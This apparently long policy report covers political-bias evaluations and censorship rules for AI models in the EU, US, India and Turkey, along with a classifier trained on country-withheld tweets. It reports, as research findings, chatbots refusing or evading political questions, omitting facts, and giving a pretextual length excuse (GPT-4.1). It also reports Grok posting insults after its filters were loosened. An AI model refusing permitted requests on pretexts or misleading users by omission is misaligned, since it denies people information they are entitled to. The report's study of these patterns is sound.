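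Meta eventually classed all 121 ads from the Kutyakalandok page as political, but this did not stop the campaign. The page used the branding of smaller opposition parties to draw votes away from Tisza. For 50 days, each time an ad ended, the operators published the same video as a new ad, in 96 percent of cases on the same day or the next. Alliance4Europe found no sign that Meta linked the identical videos or imposed a stronger penalty on the page. Liberties' April brief describes the same pattern with the National Resistance Movement, which had launched 183 political ads by late March. Meta removed many of them one by one but took no effective action against the group.

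A better content classifier would help with the cartoon, and faster review would help with the relaunched videos. Neither was necessary for the candidates' ads, because Meta had verified many of the candidates under its old disclosure system, as Liberties points out, and could have blocked paid ads from their pages without checking the content. This would also have blocked an occasional ad that the TTPA treats as private or commercial, such as one for a candidate's own business. It would not have stopped ads from groups like the National Resistance Movement, which don't appear on any list of candidates.

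## The United States: federal purchasing rules and tests of political neutrality

The Trump administration has set political conditions on the AI models that the US government buys, whereas the EU's advertising rules bind companies that serve the public. The executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Donald Trump signed on 23 July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only those large language models developed under two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order does not regulate models sold on the private market, on the grounds that the government "should be hesitant to regulate" how they work.

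### The ideas that the order names

The order treats "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as one of the most destructive ideologies in AI. It includes under DEI "critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism", along with distorting facts about race or sex and discriminating on either ground. The list does not include same-sex marriage. Americans associate all five named ideas with the left, and the order names none from the right.

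Truth-seeking means a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritizes historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality means it does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers also may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily find out about them.

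Read literally, that exception lets a developer keep a partisan judgement in a model as long as users can easily see it, though the model would still have to be a "neutral, nonpartisan" tool. Vendors can be open about such judgements by disclosing the model's specifications, its test results or its system prompt (the standing instructions given to it before a conversation). A vendor that breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time has to pay for the model's removal.

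The administration argues that ideology makes models less accurate. The order gives three examples without naming the models. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images. Another declined to celebrate the achievements of white people in pictures but did so for other races. A third asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The first example supports the argument best, because the race of the Founding Fathers is a matter of record. The second shows unequal treatment, not a false statement, and the third is a moral judgement about an absurd hypothetical. At the signing, Trump said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models "and neither do other countries", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

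Critics argue that the order takes a political position. Brookings, a Washington think tank, contrasts it with President Biden's earlier order on AI, which warned that irresponsible use of AI had worsened existing inequities and stressed protection against unlawful discrimination. The order's list of ideas it calls dogma supports the critics. Researchers study whether unconscious bias affects hiring, and a model that played down their evidence because the order calls the idea ideological would violate the truth-seeking principle. The administration can reply that the order forbids only deliberate slanting and lets users ask for any perspective. That is a fair defence of the two principles, but it doesn't explain why all the examples of dogma come from one political side.

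### From the order to contracts

The director of the White House budget office then told agencies how to apply the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) repeats both principles but omits the words "such as DEI". Agencies must request at least an acceptable use policy, documentation of the model, guidance for users and a way to report answers that violate the principles. They may also ask for details such as the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. The guidance doesn't apply to national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

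An agency can also ask about changes a vendor made to comply with the rules of any government "other than the U.S. Federal Government", which includes U.S. states such as California as well as foreign governments such as China's. A company that adapts its model to the DSA or to the UAE's content standards may therefore have to explain those changes to the agency.

Hickok (2026) objects that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and applies weak scrutiny to existing contracts. Agencies should amend those contracts where practicable, and in any case before using an option to extend them.

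The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains a contract clause with a much broader definition. By default, a model may not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". An accurate answer about climate change disfavours the viewpoint that the climate isn't changing, so the clause's requirements for accuracy and neutrality can conflict. Vendors must test for bias and check compliance again every year. The department can withhold payment if a vendor doesn't correct a serious failure. The clause does not yet apply to the contractors that run most of the department's national laboratories.

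The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of many agencies, has revised its AI contract clause more than once. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), named DEI as a dogma and barred models from refusing government requests because of a vendor's discretionary policies. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) point out in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the June draft dropped both provisions but made the duty of neutrality stricter. Technology companies then objected to the "unbiased AI principles", among other things, according to Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. In *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, Will (2026) reports that the final clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and that the phrase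 "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared from it.

| Text | Wording on ideology | What the vendor must do |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | "ideological dogmas such as DEI" | Develop the model under both principles |
| Budget office guidance, December 2025 | "ideological dogmas" | Accept contract terms and disclose documents |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure neutrality |
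| Energy Department clause, May 2026 | "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" | Ensure neutral answers by default and test for bias |
| GSA draft, June 2026 | "ideological dogma" | Ensure neutrality |
| GSA final clause, October 2026 | "unsolicited ideological content" | Make "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |

The phrase in the final clause is part of a list of things the government may test for with automated assessments, not a ban. The government can also suspend a model at any time. Under the June draft, GSA had to reveal its tests only if it penalised a vendor for bias. If it keeps them secret under the final clause too, a vendor can't know in advance whether an unprompted mention of systemic racism counts as ideological content. In China, by contrast, providers write at least some of the test questions themselves.

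GSA still plans a formal rulemaking with public comment, so the wording may change again.

### OpenAI's evaluation

American developers had begun to measure political bias before the guidance addressed it. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. The topics are issues from the main US parties' platforms, such as energy independence and immigration, and cultural issues, such as gender roles and parenting.

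Each topic has five questions: one neutral, two from a liberal perspective and two from a conservative perspective. Each pair has a mild question and an emotionally charged one. On immigration, the neutral question asks about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative question describes an invasion and asks why the military isn't stopping it. The charged liberal question calls border policy "racist" and mentions children dying.

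Another model, GPT-5 thinking, scores each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1 (very biased). It looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several are legitimate
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and its GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. The models showed little bias on neutral and mild questions and moderate bias on charged ones. They were less neutral on charged liberal questions than on charged conservative ones, but this difference is hard to interpret because the questions differ in more than their political slant. In one of OpenAI's examples, the charged liberal question is about abortion rights and its conservative counterpart is about young women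 who don't want children.

OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The total includes answers about recipes and computer code. If one response in a hundred were about politics, then by the same estimate up to 1 percent of political responses could show bias.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares a model's answers to two prompts instead of scoring a single answer. The two prompts make the same request from opposing political sides, for example about Democratic and Republican health care policies. The test has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics and covers nine types of task, including persuasive essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence.

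A grading model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks whether the two answers are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. Three paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score for even-handedness. The grader also records whether an answer acknowledges opposing views and whether the model being tested refuses to answer.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94. GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 scored 66. Anthropic considers the top four about equal. It ran the Claude models, Grok and Llama with their system prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Claude's prompt contains instructions on political neutrality, and Anthropic found that such prompts can make a substantial difference. GPT-5's lower score may therefore not reflect how even-handed ChatGPT is in normal use.

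The results didn't depend much on the grader, which matters because a company grading its own model invites suspicion. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 92 percent of their judgements of even-handedness, compared with 85 percent for human raters in a similar exercise. The two graders differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

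Two equally partisan essays pass the test of even-handedness, so a model can do well on it while giving one-sided answers. Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views in only 35 percent of its responses. One-sided answers are reasonable when users ask for partisan essays. But the test also rewards a model for presenting equally strong evidence for both sides, which is a poor standard where the evidence favours one of them. A model could therefore score well and still fail the executive order's truth-seeking principle.

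Users may also see bias in answers that a grading model scores as neutral. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly perceive some of the most popular models as left-leaning. They also found that a small change to the prompt led users to see many of the models as more neutral.

Anthropic had reported on political bias with each model since February 2025, five months before Trump signed the order, so the order probably isn't why these tests exist. But the budget office's guidance now suggests this kind of evidence, and gives "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example. In April 2026 Anthropic reported scores of 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Sonnet 4.6, which are so high that the test can no longer distinguish good models very well. OpenAI's *Election information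 and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated that October, still refers to the 2025 evaluation and gives no new scores.

### Using the tests in other countries

Both tests are about American politics. Anthropic says it did not assess international contexts. OpenAI began with American English and reports that the five kinds of bias it measures look consistent across regions, but it gives no figures.

OpenAI may well be right that the kinds of bias are consistent across countries, since a model can present opinions as its own in any language. But one of the five kinds it lists is refusing without a valid reason, and what counts as valid depends partly on the law, so a refusal that counts as bias in Ohio might be a sensible precaution in Abu Dhabi.

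The topics are harder to transfer to other countries. A developer could draw up a list for Germany from party platforms, but Saudi Arabia has no legal parties. Party platforms also leave out whatever the parties agree on. In a country where every large party supports the blasphemy law, a list based on their disputes would omit blasphemy, even though someone could go to prison for a post criticising the founder of a religion.

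A paired prompt also assumes that a dispute has two sides. India reserves some government jobs and university places for disadvantaged castes, and several groups outside the system have campaigned to join it. A pair of essays for and against caste quotas would leave out both a group that wants to be included and the existing beneficiaries who object to sharing. With $k$ positions on a topic, a full comparison needs

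$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

pairs. Four positions make six pairs, so a test the size of Anthropic's would grow from 1,350 comparisons to 8,100. An automated grader could handle that easily. It is harder to decide which positions deserve equal treatment, and Anthropic's averages already give every pair the same weight, however much or little the public cares about the topic.

The language of the prompt also matters when the topic is schooling in a minority language. In Catalonia, the choice of Catalan or Spanish for a question about schools can suggest a political side. A tester would have to ask every question in both languages and compare the answers across languages and positions. In its guidance, the budget office accepts that some benchmarks will need to compare languages, but it doesn't connect this to political disputes.

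The most serious problem arises when countries disagree about a massacre. France recognises the Ottoman killings of Armenians as genocide, and Turkey rejects the term. A pair of prompts asking for the best case on each side treats the question as open, which many historians would consider biased. Anthropic wants Claude to represent multiple perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus", so whoever writes the pairs must first decide whether a consensus exists, and in whose country. Scoring each answer by both sides' criteria, as Ashraf and colleagues did in Arabic, avoids that decision. This method can show which side an answer would offend, but it can't establish which side is right about the facts.

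## One classifier trained on five countries' withheld tweets

Anthropic and OpenAI had to choose the political positions before they could test a model's neutrality. The posts that governments have persuaded companies to hide are a record of what those governments object to, and a model can learn from that record without a written definition. In *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing*, Yadav, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on English-language tweets from 2011 to 2020 to predict whether Twitter had withheld them in Germany, France, India, Turkey or Russia.

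### How Twitter withheld a tweet

Until January 2012, Twitter (now X) could only remove a tweet for the whole world. Twitter (2012) then announced that it could withhold a tweet in a single country, and gave French and German bans on pro-Nazi content as examples of relevant laws. People in that country would see a notice in place of the tweet. The company said it would act only on legal requests it considered valid and would not filter tweets in advance.

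Researchers can study these decisions because Twitter recorded them in the data it made available to software developers. Twitter's *New withheld content fields API responses* (2012) describes two fields that Twitter added for this. One listed the countries where Twitter was withholding the content, and the other showed whether it was withholding one tweet or the whole account. Neither field gave the legal reason.

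Withheld tweets are an unrepresentative sample of illegal speech. In *About country withheld content*, X asks people who want something removed to report it under the company's own rules first, and to request withholding only if it doesn't break them. A neo-Nazi tweet that broke both German law and Twitter's rules could therefore be removed worldwide without ever being labeled as withheld in Germany. The labels mostly mark tweets that a country wanted removed but the company's rules allowed.

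A withheld account loses much of its audience. Çetinkaya and Elmas (2025), in *State & Geopolitical Censorship on Twitter (X)*, compared 197 accounts before and after they were withheld. Likes and retweets fell by about a quarter, and follower growth fell by about 90 percent, from around 140 new followers a day to 15 in the month afterwards. The accounts kept posting, but somewhat less.

### Where the labels came from

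The tweets came from a public archive holding 1 percent of everything posted on Twitter. For *A Dataset of State-Censored Tweets*, Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer (2021) searched the archive for the field that marks a tweet as withheld and found 583,437 such tweets from 155,715 users. Thirteen countries appeared in the data, but Turkey, Germany, France, India and Russia accounted for 98 percent of the tweets.

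Restricting the experiment to English affects these countries very differently. The table shows the number of withheld tweets by language, excluding retweets. The last column shows the percentage in English among withheld tweets in the five most frequent languages for each country.

| Withheld in | English | Other languages of interest | English share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 33,742 | German 3,160 | 76% |
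| France | 18,526 | French 632 | 91% |
| Turkey | 26,101 | Turkish 73,959 | 25% |
| India | 1,719 | Urdu 2,262, Hindi 73 | 39% |
| Russia | 3,968 | Ukrainian 2,441, Russian 1,030 | 42% |

An English-only classifier misses most of the tweets withheld in Turkey. It covers nearly all of those withheld in France, but few of them are in French. Elmas and colleagues found that most affected users lived outside the country where their tweets were withheld, and that users whose tweets were withheld in France and Germany were most often in the United States. Popular hashtags in both sets of tweets included "WhiteGenocide", a far-right slogan. The classifier's "French" decisions are therefore largely about English-language posts from abroad, and we can learn little from them about how French people argue with each other about religion or immigration.

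Some labels also don't depend on what the tweet says. When Twitter withheld an account, it withheld everything the account had posted, including harmless retweets. Elmas and colleagues found withheld retweets of Jack Dorsey, Twitter's co-founder, whose original tweets were still visible. Nearly half of the tweets still withheld in December 2020 came from accounts withheld in full. A classifier given only the text has to treat a retweet of Dorsey as an example of forbidden speech.

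The opposite problem arises when the text is harmless but an attached video is not. *Online censorship is growing in Modi's India* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2021) describes a video of a mob beating a 72-year-old man in Muslim clothing and cutting off his beard. After a legal demand, Twitter withheld tweets sharing the video from users in India. If a tweet had shared it with only the words "watch this", the text would have given a classifier no evidence of what the video showed.

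### Five decisions about each tweet

Yadav and colleagues used a multi-label design, in which the model makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each country. A tweet withheld in both Germany and France has two labels, and one that Twitter withheld nowhere has none. The usual form of this design estimates

$$p_c(x) = \sigma\left(w_c \cdot h(x) + b_c\right)$$

for each country $c$. Here $h(x)$ is the network's numerical summary of tweet $x$, which all five countries share. The weights $w_c$ and the constant $b_c$ belong to one country, and the function $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. In this setup a country's rule is a set of numbers inside the model, and adding a sixth country requires examples from that country.

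The model also needs examples of tweets that Twitter did not withhold. At least half of the posts in the experiment have no country label, but Yadav and colleagues don't explain where these came from. Elmas and colleagues had collected 22 million other tweets connected with the affected users and suggested using the unwithheld ones as negative examples. Those would make a much harder test than random tweets, because one person may write about Kashmir in both a withheld tweet and a visible one.

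### The scores

The main measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged tweets that Twitter had withheld) and recall (the share of withheld tweets that the model flagged). With $TP$ for correct flags, $FP$ for false positives and $FN$ for false negatives,

$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN}$$

and the scores below multiply this by 100. If Twitter withheld 100 tweets in India and the model flagged 100, of which 86 were right, it would score 86.

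The best trained models scored about 93 overall, with each country weighted by its number of posts. Scores ranged from about 86 for India and Russia to 95 for France. India and Russia have by far the fewest English tweets in the source dataset, so their lower scores may reflect a lack of examples more than any special difficulty in their rules.

The paper is inconsistent about which model scored highest. Its text gives the top score, 93.39, to Pythia, an open research model, but the summary row of its results table gives that score to Meta's Llama 3.2. The text is right, because the country scores, weighted by number of posts, average about 93.4 for Pythia and 92.9 for Llama 3.2. The summary row has the two scores swapped, though the difference is too small to matter much.

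General models that had not trained on the withheld tweets did far worse. The best scored about 54, but this is an unweighted average across countries on the validation data, so it isn't directly comparable with 93. Pythia's unweighted average is about 91, which is 37 points higher. A general model may have learned that Germany bans Nazi propaganda and that Turkey prosecutes insults to its president, but it can't determine which posts people reported.

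Even the best score would be far lower on a live service, where withheld tweets are rare. At Twitter's 2012 rate of a billion tweets every four days, a 1 percent sample over eight years would contain about 7.3 billion tweets, so the 583,437 withheld ones are roughly one in 12,500. Suppose a classifier catches 93 percent of withheld tweets and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. On a test set split half and half, its F1 is about 94. In a million ordinary tweets, it would catch 74 of the 80 withheld ones and wrongly flag about 50,000 others.

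Another reason for caution is that a model can score well by recognising authors. If tweets by one prolific account appear in both the training and test data, the model may learn that account's favourite hashtags and slogans instead of a general rule. Çetinkaya and Elmas avoided this in a test on whole accounts by keeping each account in only one part of the data. They took their comparison accounts from people who had retweeted withheld accounts, so the two groups had similar interests. Their best model reached an F1 of 73.

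That result is weaker than it sounds, because about 41 percent of the accounts were withheld and a program that predicted "withheld" every time would score about 59. The stricter design may not explain the whole drop from 93 to 73, since the two studies also differ in other ways. One classified tweets and the other classified accounts, and Çetinkaya and Elmas built on a model trained mainly on English tweets, which would have been a handicap with Turkish accounts. Their study is still the better guide to how a classifier would do with people whose tweets weren't in its training data.

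### Political in India and Turkey, harmful in Germany and France

Yadav and colleagues also tried to find out why the countries objected to these tweets. The main reason was harmful content in Germany and France, and political content in India and Turkey. A language model assigned the categories, and people checked only a small sample of its work.

The data that Elmas and colleagues collected also fit this pattern. The most popular hashtag among users withheld in India was "Kashmir". In Turkey, the top hashtags included "Afrin", a Syrian town that the Turkish army captured in 2018, and "YPG", the Kurdish militia that had held it. The number of newly withheld users in Turkey peaked during the Afrin operation.

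The line between "harmful" and "political" is unclear, though. A tweet about "white genocide" makes a claim about immigration policy, and a tweet praising the YPG supports an armed group that Turkey considers terrorist. Çetinkaya and Elmas describe the Turkish accounts in much the same data as "promoting militant propaganda", which sounds more like harmful content. A Turkish prosecutor would probably agree, while many Kurds would call the same posts political. The language model's categories can't settle this, because choosing between the two words already requires a judgement about whose speech is legitimate.

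The model also had to infer the reason from the tweet. The actual reason, where there is one, is in the court order or legal demand. Twitter published many of these documents in a database called Lumen. Matching tweets to them would be a much better test, but it would be slow. Elmas and colleagues explain that a researcher has to request each demand separately, solve a captcha and open a PDF to find the tweets it covers.

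Yadav and colleagues explained individual decisions using Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a prediction among the words that contributed to it. This can show, for example, that a classifier relies heavily on a place name, but it explains the classifier's behaviour, not the government's. If the training data contain many withheld tweets about Afrin, the word will count against a tweet whether the author is praising the YPG or reporting on a hospital.

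### Past enforcement and present law

The experiment shows that one network can learn five countries' decisions at once. Each country has its own output, so the network doesn't need a single definition of "political" or "harmful". A company with enough past cases could build a similar classifier for its own moderators.

But the network learns which tweets a government complained about and Twitter agreed to withhold. For a tweet $x$ and a given country,

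$$P(\text{withheld} \mid x) = P(\text{request} \mid x) \times P(\text{Twitter agrees} \mid \text{request}, x)$$

and illegality affects both factors without determining either. Officials don't report every illegal tweet, and Elmas and colleagues note that Twitter complied with only 31.2 percent of the 42,200 requests it received in the first half of 2020. A tweet that a government wanted to hide and Twitter left up counts as acceptable in the training data. The classifier therefore learns Twitter's willingness to resist as well as the government's wishes, and that willingness can change with the company's owner.

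The governments' targets change too. In March 2025 X withheld the account of Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul, in Turkey, where the main opposition party had just announced him as its presidential candidate. The account had 10 million followers. A classifier trained on tweets up to 2020 would probably not have predicted this, because he had become a candidate without changing his vocabulary. If a company retrained the classifier on the new decisions, it might start flagging other posts that sound like an opposition politician's.

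Turkish law might permit a tweet calling for Kurdish-language schools, but the classifier could still flag it if many of the withheld tweets about Kurdish identity came from accounts linked to the YPG. Researchers could check this by testing pairs of tweets on the same subject, one supporting an armed group and one asking for lessons in Kurdish. The overall F1 score doesn't show whether the classifier can tell such tweets apart, and most of the score may come from the easier task of distinguishing tweets about Kashmir from tweets about "white genocide".

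### India's advisory after Gemini's answer

Country withholding applies to posts, but governments now object to chatbots' answers as well. In early 2024 a user asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist. Gemini replied that he had been "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist", as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *A tale of two advisories*. According to Nover's *A warning from India*, the reasons Gemini gave included his party's Hindu nationalist ideology and crackdown on dissent.

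Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior minister for information technology and a member of Modi's party, said that Google had broken Indian law and that a company could not use its model's unreliability as an excuse. Gemini had cited experts as the source of the accusation in its answer, so a rule about stance would have to specify whether reporting an accusation counts as making it.

The ministry (MeitY) targeted the release of AI models, since Gemini had made no public post to withhold. In its advisory of 1 March 2024, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), it complained that platforms were neglecting their legal duties. Platforms had to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering unreliable AI models to users in India, according to Tech Policy Press' *The many questions about India's new AI advisory*. They also had to ensure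 that their systems did not allow bias or discrimination or threaten the integrity of elections.

The permission requirement lasted two weeks. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped it (IAPP, *India's foray into regulating AI*). Companies could now release an unreliable model if they labelled it, but they still had to keep users from producing unlawful content with it. *India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024) takes the reversal as evidence that the government can adapt quickly. The reversal also left companies with little guidance on the original question, because labelling Gemini as possibly unreliable doesn't affect whether a sentence about Modi is lawful.

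Neither advisory was binding. ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* explains that platforms could contest such documents or delay acting on them without consequence. On 30 March 2026 the ministry proposed a rule that would make compliance with its advisories a condition of "safe harbour", which protects platforms from liability for their users' posts. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, objected that the rule would give the ministry a sweeping power to issue binding instructions, according to PTI's *Meity moots IT rules tweaks to mandate platforms' compliance with advisories, SOPs* (2026).

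The same draft would require ordinary users who comment on current affairs to follow a "Code of Ethics", as Human Rights Watch's *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026) points out. A platform applying that rule would need to identify posts about current affairs by their topic, even when they harm nobody. In August an official said the ministry might bring the part about advisories into force separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026).

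Other changes are already in effect. In February 2026 the government cut the time platforms have to remove unlawful content from 36 hours to three. That leaves little time for legal review, so companies may rely more on software that imitates earlier decisions, with the same problems as in the Twitter experiment. The ministry has also kept issuing advisories. During protests in October it urged platforms to act quickly on misleading content and to add labels and context, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY urges platforms to act quickly on misleading content amid protests* (2026).

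Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reported on 2 December that the Indian ministry's latest advisory asked platforms to show affected users the government's notices, including the alleged violation. If users published the notices, researchers could compare the official reasons with the ones a language model guesses. But the advisory leaves out the orders most likely to concern politics, which are blocking orders under Section 69A of the Information Technology Act. That section covers threats to national security and public order, among other things.

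### Turkey's order on Grok

Turkey could use its existing powers against Grok because the chatbot posts its answers publicly on X. In July 2025, after an update that reportedly loosened Grok's safety filters, users who asked it about political and religious figures got vulgar replies. Bianet's *Turkish court orders ban on Grok over profane responses* names the targets as President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and the Prophet Muhammad.

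On 9 July a criminal court in Ankara ordered a block that probably covered only some of the chatbot Grok's content. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) and Al-Monitor's *In first AI crackdown, Turkey blocks access to some Grok content* (2025) both describe a partial block, though Bianet described a nationwide ban. Yaman Akdeniz, a Turkish expert on internet law quoted in Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025), put the number of blocked posts at about 50. Al-Monitor calls the block the country's first censorship of AI content.

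The order gave the same kind of protection to Erdoğan, a serving politician, Atatürk, a statesman who died in 1938, and Muhammad, the founder of Islam. Insulting them can bring up to four years in prison, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey bans content of X's AI chatbot Grok amid criminal probe*. The offence depends on how someone speaks about these figures, so a polite answer about Erdoğan's record or Muhammad's life is not necessarily an insult. When a chatbot writes the words, it is less clear who commits the offence, as in the French case over Grok's posts about Auschwitz.

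Blocking 50 posts also doesn't change the model, so a user in Istanbul could ask the same question again and get a new insult that no court had listed. To prevent that, the developer has to change the model, filter its answers or have it refuse. Yadav and colleagues compared DeepSeek's models with OpenAI's and found that refusals vary by developer too.

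## What chatbots from different countries refuse to discuss

A chatbot can avoid a political subject by refusing to discuss it or by leaving awkward facts out of its answer. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) measured both by asking 14 models from 2024 to "tell me about" each of 2,371 political figures, in whichever of the six official UN languages a model supported. About 3.3 percent of the 156,486 answers were refusals. Another 8.8 percent didn't match the person's Wikipedia page, and the study left these out of the rest of its analysis.

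### Refusals and omissions about political figures

Some of the models refused most often when asked about people from their developer's own country. Russia's GigaChat and YandexGPT had their highest refusal rates for figures born in Russia, and both refused very often when asked in Russian. China's DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about anyone else. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. Many of the other models had no clear home-country pattern.

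Omissions are harder to measure because someone has to decide what a complete answer would contain. Noels and colleagues compared each model's answer with the others'. If at least 80 percent of the models that described a person mentioned a war crime, for example, the researchers counted its absence from any other model's answer as an omission. They did the same for human rights and the UN's development goals, and for praise as well as accusations. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures, but by this measure it often omitted information about them.

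Noels and colleagues conclude that this censorship, a word they use even where nobody may have intended it, mostly follows the provider's home audience. The evidence is much better for refusals than for omissions. On crimes, the models reached a consensus about only 9 of the 57 figures born in China. The 80 percent rule also has a blind spot. Three of the 14 models were Chinese, and if all three describe a person without mentioning an accusation, at most

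$$\frac{11}{14} \approx 78.6\%$$

of the models can mention it, so there is no consensus and the method finds no omission. It can also err the other way, because most of the models were Western and a Chinese or Russian model may simply disagree with them.

### Questions about Chinese politics

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) covers one country in more depth. Pan and Xu put 145 questions to four Chinese models and five American ones, mostly in both Chinese and English, and repeated each question in 100 conversations. The topics came from posts that Chinese censors had removed, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages. The questions were compiled in June 2023, and seven of the nine models also date from that year.

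When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, a DeepSeek model from 2025 refused 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the American models refused more than 2.8 percent of the time, and GPT-4o, the other 2025 entry, never refused.

A program found the refusals by looking for stock phrases in short answers, so a long evasive answer wasn't counted as one. Pan and Xu caught some of those evasive answers by also checking whether answers contained the key facts. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

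The gap between Chinese and American models was far smaller in a March 2025 comparison by Yadav and colleagues. A DeepSeek model refused 47 percent of 1,360 prompts from a public collection about political censorship in China, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini refused 41 percent. The DeepSeek model refused more prompts about historical movements and riots, political parties, leaders and human rights, while GPT-4o-mini refused more about religious freedom, forced organ harvesting and organised crime.

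An American model might decline some requests about organised crime or organ harvesting in any country because it was trained to treat them as dangerous. A high refusal rate on prompts about China is therefore weak evidence of Chinese political control unless the refused subjects are also politically sensitive there. The DeepSeek model was a version of Alibaba's Qwen that DeepSeek had trained further on answers from its own R1 model, so its refusals could come from either company's training.

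### The same Wikipedia pages, again and again

Both of those comparisons tested models at a single point in time, but companies change their models without announcing it. To track such changes, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) ran the same test every two weeks from July to September 2025 in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. They told models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues. Most of the issues came from the Pew Research Center, and 20 came from research on Chinese censorship. DeepSeek received the pages in both English and machine-translated Chinese. The researchers also ran the English pages through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate classifier that flags harmful text.

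| System | Refused or flagged, all topics | Chinese sensitive topics | Category refused or flagged most |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% | US political figures |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% | Politics and government |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 2.4% | 5.2% | Chinese sensitive topics |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025), English | 2.5% | 31.4% | Chinese sensitive topics |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025), Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% | Chinese sensitive topics |

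An American classifier flagged Chinese sensitive topics most often, probably because of violence, which accounted for 81.5 percent of everything it flagged. The Chinese topics it flagged most included peasant rebellions and the one-child policy. It also flagged a text about Joe Biden's family that described the car accident that killed his first wife and daughter. In English, DeepSeek most often refused to discuss freedom of speech, liberalism and the persecution of intellectuals, and violence is a less obvious explanation for those refusals.

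GPT-4.1 refused most often on pages about Biden, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. However, about 70 percent of its refusals cited the length of the text. It gave length as one reason for not repeating a page on the persecution of Uyghurs, yet it repeated longer pages more than 380 times. GPT-5 refused less often, which fits OpenAI's stated aim of reducing refusals. Models also score better on OpenAI's own test of political bias when they refuse less.

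Refusals also changed during the audit. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent, while GPT-5's did not rise. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing two pages about abortion, the same week Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who distribute abortion pills. OpenAI had not announced a change on abortion.

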